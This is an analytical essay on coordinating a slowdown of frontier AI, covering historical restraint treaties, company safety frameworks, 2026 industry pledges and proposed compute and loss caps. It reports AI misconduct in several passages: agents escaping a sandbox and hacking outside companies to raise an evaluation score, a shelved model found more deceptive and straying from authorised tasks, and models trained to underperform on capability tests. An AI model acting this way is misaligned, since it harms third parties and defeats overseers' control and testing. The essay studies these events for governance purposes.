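The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972 and which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already abandoned its own programme in 1969 and could rely on nuclear weapons instead. Any country with a vaccine industry could cheat, because vaccines and biological weapons can be made with much of the same equipment, and the treaty provides for no routine inspections.

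The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop in 1992.

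The convention is still in force despite the scandal. Many countries probably keep to it because they see little military use for germs, which are slow and hard to control. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before the end of the century. These chemicals, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Later amendments turned the reduction into a phase-out, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the agreement.

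DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the replacements. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for controlling AI, mentions one family of these replacements, hydrofluorocarbons. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the switch away from CFCs, and members made it costly to stay out by restricting trade with countries that did.

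Scientists all over the world sample the air that a cheating factory pollutes. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Even with worldwide sampling, exposing the cheating took about six years, four times as long as a full-speed takeoff in Gan's model.

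### Which conditions mattered

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and it separates nuclear tests from missiles because the two cases differ.

| Case | Few parties | Visible activity | Substitutes | Modest loss | Shared view of danger | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA experiments | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Seven months, then looser limits |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Never began |
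| 1963 test ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since 1963 |
| Missile limits | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | 1972 to 2026, with gaps |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Since 1975, but not in the Soviet Union |
| CFCs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Since 1989 |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | |

Having few parties seems to matter least. The Baruch Plan needed only two powers to agree and failed, while the Montreal Protocol eventually covered every country. In the cases that lasted, the parties had substitutes and suffered only a modest loss by giving up the technology. Most countries could easily do without either CFCs or biological weapons, but CFCs could be detected in the atmosphere, whereas a secret weapons programme left no trace there. The DNA pause held even though compliance wasn't visible, perhaps because it was short and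 its participants expected it to end.

### How frontier AI compares

Only a few developers lead frontier AI, but open-weight models are so close behind that a long pause by the leaders would soon need many more participants.

AI development is about as visible to outsiders as missiles were in 1972. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, but a satellite can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor. A limit on what outsiders can count might also push developers to seek gains that are harder to observe, as the cap on missile launchers did. For example, developers with a fixed number of chips could put more effort into better algorithms.

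Existing models are a partial substitute for new ones, since companies could keep selling them and scientists could keep using them. But these models would not give a government the military advantage it might expect from superintelligence.

AI compares worst with past cases on commercial loss. DuPont could have lost its whole CFC business with little effect on the company, whereas selling access to frontier AI is Anthropic's main business. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the loss but not remove it.

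People still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, although some company heads and many AI researchers now favour slowing its development. Restraint may not require complete agreement. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, two weeks before the release of the measurements that firmly tied CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole.

### Is restraint ordinary?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people wrongly treat slowing a technology as radical. She lists her guesses at valuable technologies that societies have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. Another of her examples is the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year.

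Grace also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Coordination often needs no agreement, either. People everywhere avoid eating sand because nobody gains by eating it. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop them.

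The comparison with sand works only when the danger is extreme. In the two-company example at the start, both companies raced despite a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The three run a company that sells automation and benefit if people believe them, but none of the five cases refutes their point. The superpowers limited their missiles only after each had enough to destroy the other.

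Grace's side can point to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which values the geoengineering that countries have forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a cooler climate would also benefit countries that did nothing, so none falls behind by waiting. A rival's temptation to cheat depends on how much of the gain it can keep from others.

Nuclear weapons are a better test. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. So states sometimes give up even an enormous military advantage. However, some of those states could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and only South Africa has built its own and then given them up. This suggests that states behind in a race are easier to hold back than those in the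 lead.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying such a technology may be possible, and say only that developers can't give it up for good. Pacing requires only delay, so even if they are right about where AI will end up, they have not shown that developers couldn't take two more years to get there.

### What so few cases can support

Maas points out that people remember the dangerous weapons that exist and forget the ones that nobody built, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which still need proper study. But a list of abandoned technologies makes restraint look easier than it is if some of them were merely impractical. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were abandoned partly because of their cost.

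If one counts three successes in five attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even treating the five as a random sample, which they are not. The cases also cannot show which condition was responsible for the successes, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways.

Past cases are most useful for ruling out simple claims. Rivals do sometimes hold back, so restraint on AI is possible in principle. A treaty that nobody can check may fail from its first day, even if most of its members are sincere. For AI, the record gives more hope for a short pause, or for a limit that outsiders can see and companies can afford, than for a lasting ban. Maas warns against much optimism, because AI lacks several things that made earlier restraint easier. AI earns money at every stage of development, while some abandoned technologies would have earned nothing until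 they were finished. A single institution also often controlled the earlier work and could cancel it, which no institution can do with AI.

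## What restraint have developers and governments shown so far?

AI developers have mostly promised to test their models more carefully, which sets them back less than slowing down would. The clearest exceptions are OpenAI's training pauses of 2026, the longest of which lasted about two weeks. No government has yet limited how fast a developer may go.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer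 scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No leading developer announced a pause. In May, Google revealed that it was training Gemini, which it released in December to compete with GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Musk introduced his own AI company, xAI, the next day. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months, but that doesn't show the letter worked, because flagship models took so long to build that there would probably have been a gap anyway.

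In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release and better protect the models against theft. These promises may have made releases safer, but they did not limit how fast the companies could develop new models.

### Promises with a way out

Company safety frameworks came closer to a promise to stop. In these frameworks, a developer names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and says which safeguards it will need before going further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write their own and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

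Most of the leading companies also wrote down what they might do if a rival did not hold back. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but allowed an exception for an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to admit how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

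Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

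In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone whenever its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

A clause of this kind can help keep a race slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms hold back because each knows that the other will speed up if it does, and a published clause makes that threat explicit. But the threat can't deter a rival that wants to race anyway. One reckless developer could then trigger the clause and allow the others to relax, and each company that relaxed would strengthen the case for the next to do so.

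Anthropic's argument that it would add little risk also depends on the most reckless developer creating nearly all of the danger. In Gan's model, three racing companies each create a third of the danger, so a company that gives up its own restraint increases it considerably.

### Mythos Preview and the June essay

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its new model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

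The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders a head start and cost Anthropic some sales. It slowed the spread of a capability but probably didn't slow the next advance, since a company can keep using a model it withholds from the public.

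Five days before that release, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. According to Axios, this made Anthropic the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic described what a joint pause would need but did not offer to stop alone, consistent with the policy it had adopted in February.

The US government became more cautious at about the same time. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that President Trump began his term by ordering officials to end his predecessor's rules on advanced AI. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a memorandum on national security, which Klare reads as a turn towards closer supervision. Trump presented both as ways to speed up the adoption of advanced AI, so they are weak evidence that the government wants to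 slow its development.

### The break-in and the employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Altman said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

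Later that month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so it was not a staff protest against management.

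The signatories asked for much less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The statement may still have made a later slowdown easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. A company in a stag hunt needs some confidence that its rival will hold back too, and seeing that rival's chief scientists sign a call for pacing should raise that confidence. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the necessary mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

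### 12 September

On September 9, Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". An Anthropic researcher resigned at about the same time and publicly warned of the threat to humanity.

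Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
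2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. The heads of rival companies responded over the next nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz says he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down.

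Four rivals publicly supported a slower pace on the same day, which was new, but none said how much slower. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work such as monitoring takes resources. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, because nobody knows how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

The evaluators are easier to check. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of admitting evaluators, which a company can do without consulting anyone, but not necessarily of an agreement between competitors to develop more slowly. Amodei expected some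 kinds of coordination to need government support.

### Objections from the White House and the industry

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, replied that slowing down would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are meant to restrain.

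Sacks's dare is a reasonable but inconclusive test of the companies' sincerity, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down first. But Sacks named two companies, and if they could see each other's progress, they would have had less reason to wait for each other. They could at least have published a target for how much of their compute would go to capability research. Amodei accepts part of the argument about adversaries. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead allows, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

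Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026), although Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' letter. Zuckerberg's opposition is a serious obstacle to a voluntary slowdown, because Meta can afford to keep racing, and a company that slows down loses more if a well-funded rival keeps going.

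Trump resisted calls for new safety rules. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By the start of October, Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite* (2026).

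### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump brought the companies to the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now prefers for AI in general. He signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

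1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
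4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). For now, the accord creates no penalties or new legal requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

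The White House accord changes less than its list of practices suggests. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of them. OpenAI already had a mechanism to keep the model behind the Hugging Face attack off the internet, but the model got around it. More auditing could catch such failures earlier, but the accord gives auditors no reason to ask a company to slow down if they find that its controls work.

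The auditors' reports also go to the company's own board, so rivals can't use them to see how fast the company is moving. Evaluators with the access Amodei proposed could do more, because they would report incidents and check training as well as finished models. But they too would have to be free to share what they learned about a company's pace.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord adds xAI and a formal chain of reporting inside each company to what the 2023 commitments covered, but like them it does not limit the speed of AI development.

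Other governments have also stopped at declarations. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published on 10 November, governments recognised that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of AI's risks alone. They also promised to encourage widespread adoption of AI. Team Human, a new public movement described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), demands a firmer international agreement, one that would slow AI down.

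### What companies stopped on their own

The table lists the main steps companies took on their own in 2026. Most of the OpenAI entries come from the company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, and Reuters reported the shelved model in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

| Company | Dates | What it held back | What continued or followed |
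|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 April to 9 June | General release of Mythos-class models | Selected organisations used Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Other training |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Product launches on 29 September |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
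| Anthropic | Pledged 12 September, under way by November | Nothing | Outside evaluators work with the company |

The September pause is the strongest case of restraint because it stopped frontier development itself. OpenAI halted the work after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and restarted it without live internet access. OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which should make any later pause quicker, whether OpenAI chooses it or a government requires it.

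The 11-day pause was more useful for the repairs OpenAI made than for the time it gained. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so by the equation used earlier for a 12-month pause, stopping for 11 days at the start of an 18-month takeoff would delay its end by only about four days.

OpenAI made a larger commercial sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch during a close race, which is good evidence that its tests can block a release. But customers had a newer model within about two months, so the decision delayed a release but doesn't show that OpenAI slowed the research behind it.

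OpenAI also gave up the chance to go public in 2026. Altman said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was a sacrifice of a kind, but OpenAI was soon seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic raised more than three times that amount around its own stock-market debut.

In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun to follow some of the principles he wants Congress to enact, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He called these first steps that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time. Until Anthropic formalises them, it can drop them, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

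Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry by example. He asks researchers who choose Anthropic over a rival because of a safety practice to tell the rival why, and says other companies soon become interested in that practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators shows that imitation can work for measures that barely slow a company down. Amodei admits that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field.

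### The autumn's releases and money

The race did not visibly slow after 12 September. On the day of the accord, during its training pause, OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products, including a personal assistant. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

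Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was already on the market. Investors had a large stake in continued progress. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

In October, the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some capability in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, after Berkowitz had written in September that nobody in China was reconsidering in the same way. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot made one ability less dangerous while improving the model overall, much as Anthropic had done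 with the safeguards on Fable 5.

These releases do not prove that the promises were empty. Companies had probably started work on most of the autumn's models before September, and a moderate slowdown would be hard to see from outside. Even if companies halved their capability research, as in Gan's example, they would still release models at a pace that looked fast. Figures for how each company divided its compute before and after 12 September would be far better evidence than a list of launches.

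### A first stage, or words that serve the leaders?

On a hopeful reading, 2026 was the first stage of coordination. Companies that had ignored the 2023 letter publicly agreed that they should slow down, and two of them promised to let outsiders in to check. Setting up checks before limits makes sense, because no company can keep to a common pace without knowing how fast the others are going. Similarly, the nuclear powers limited their missiles only once they could count each other's by satellite.

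On a sceptical reading, the leaders were protecting themselves. They gave their endorsements 51 days before the midterm elections. At the time, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban its most advanced forms. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Standards that the leaders write for themselves could also be harder for smaller competitors to meet.

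In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a racing firm can gain from a rule that binds everyone, so a self-interested company may sincerely want one. The companies' actions are more informative than their motives. OpenAI paused training in July and September after failures of its own models, and the models that both companies withheld had shown dangerous abilities or done badly in tests. A company with no intention of pacing its development might make all of these decisions to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment.

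The evidence therefore gives more reason for hope about outside checks than about slowing development. Anthropic has given evaluators access, and OpenAI has shown that it can stop its most advanced work and restart it. No developer has yet slowed a successful project because its rivals agreed to do the same, rather than because it had an accident to repair.

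## Could one country hold its developers to a common pace?

The US government could probably make American developers slow down together, but the companies might break the law if they agreed to do it among themselves. Researchers and the companies have proposed several kinds of limit a government could impose. The hardest part is choosing one that outsiders can check and companies can't easily evade.

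### Why companies can't simply agree

Under US antitrust law, courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* But courts condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

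A safety argument might fail even if a court agreed to weigh benefits and harms. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust statute. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost could owe triple damages, and even winning might take years in court.

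The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. An early design, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), has developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses related work, and the others do the same once notified. They resume after studying the danger, adding safeguards and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The table gives the paper's four versions with Felstead's view of each.

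| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low |
| Collective agreement | Promises to each other | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which triggers the pauses | Lower, but still a joint restraint in practice |
| Legal requirement | A law that requires tests and pauses | Largely gone |

Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make an agreement more likely to hold, but they would also be the evidence that an illegal agreement existed. The voluntary version is legally safe because it lacks these features, and for the same reason it would do little to restrain developers in a prisoner's dilemma.

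The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. They could use the guidance to explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. That would help, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute would protect developers better, because obeying a legal order is not a conspiracy. Felstead doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

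### What a rule could limit

A government that wanted to set a common pace would have to choose what to measure.

| Limit on | What inspectors check | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips used to train each model | Better algorithms |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Records of what every chip is doing | Disguising research as safety work or customer service |
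| Age of the models that help with research | Which models did which work | Using a new model on chips nobody watches |
| Assessed risk | Whether a company's safety arguments are convincing | Putting pressure on the assessors |
| Measured capability | Test results, including for unreleased models | Training models to do badly on the tests |

Training compute is the simplest of these to define, but a limit on it would weaken as developers learned to do more with the same chips. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks these efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

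### The AI Futures Project's schemes

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to pace its own developers, starting with the easiest to carry out.

The easiest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to leave idle any compute they weren't using to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data for the restart, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

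The next scheme would let development continue slowly. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay for the work and give its rivals the benefit. But companies might keep their best methods out of work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to real systems. The group therefore suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

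Instead of these minimum shares, a rule could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. The public would then usually get a new model before the company used it to help build its successor. It would also take longer for AI systems to become able to sabotage research or pass on their own goals to the next model. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement is close would have less reason to oppose this rule, because it would be only a small burden if AI turns out to speed up research only a little.

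The most ambitious scheme is the cap on assessed risk, the source of the 40% estimate that Gan uses. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. The group admits this is an enormous risk to allow. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate. The cap would reward companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. For example, a company could lower its assessed risk by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow.

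In August, the group called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal system. By the end of November, Westover (2026) had argued on the group's blog that *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors would have to rely on rough judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Waiting for a model to fail might also leave too little time to slow down.

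The group now favours limiting the share of compute that companies use for capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15%, with auditors verifying how companies use their compute. Their example company starts with a research share of 64%. Most of the compute it frees goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%.

Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Under Gan's formula, cutting the research share from 50% to 15% at the start of takeoff would add only about seven months, because compute keeps growing. The true delay could easily lie outside that range, but both figures are far shorter than the delay on which Gan's 6% estimate is based.

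The source of the compute for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, finds that taking compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. But the model sets a deadline for every capability, which rules out long delays. The result therefore shows how much a government could gain if it refused to wait long, but doesn't show that waiting is useless.

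Almost any of these rules would need a record of how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break even a rule that never mentions compute by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Companies could start publishing audited records now, before anyone agrees on a limit.

### Capping how well a model predicts text

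OpenAI has suggested limiting capability itself. In an essay of 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring capability by a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text.

Suppose a model predicts three words in a row and gives the words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, the same as if it had given each word a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 here.

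OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want developers to agree on safeguards before each increase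 in capability.

Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss would still work if developers found more efficient ways to pretrain, but it would not control how fast they approached the limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. A limit set 0.05 below the current level would take about four months to reach at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

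Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. The table compares OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, as the Japanese site oaoage reported in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

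| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable on this index. Kaplan adds that developers could change a model's loss by adjusting how they train it or format the test. Such a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

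A cap on loss could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, since developers would put more effort into the later stages of training.

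Kaplan's objection is strongest against a cap on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would also track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A bigger gap in OpenAI's plan is that nobody outside the companies would check the numbers. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so their figures can't be compared directly. An outside evaluator could keep its own secret test and run it on every company's models, including unreleased ones.

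### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to set the pace. His November essay outlines a federal law with five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

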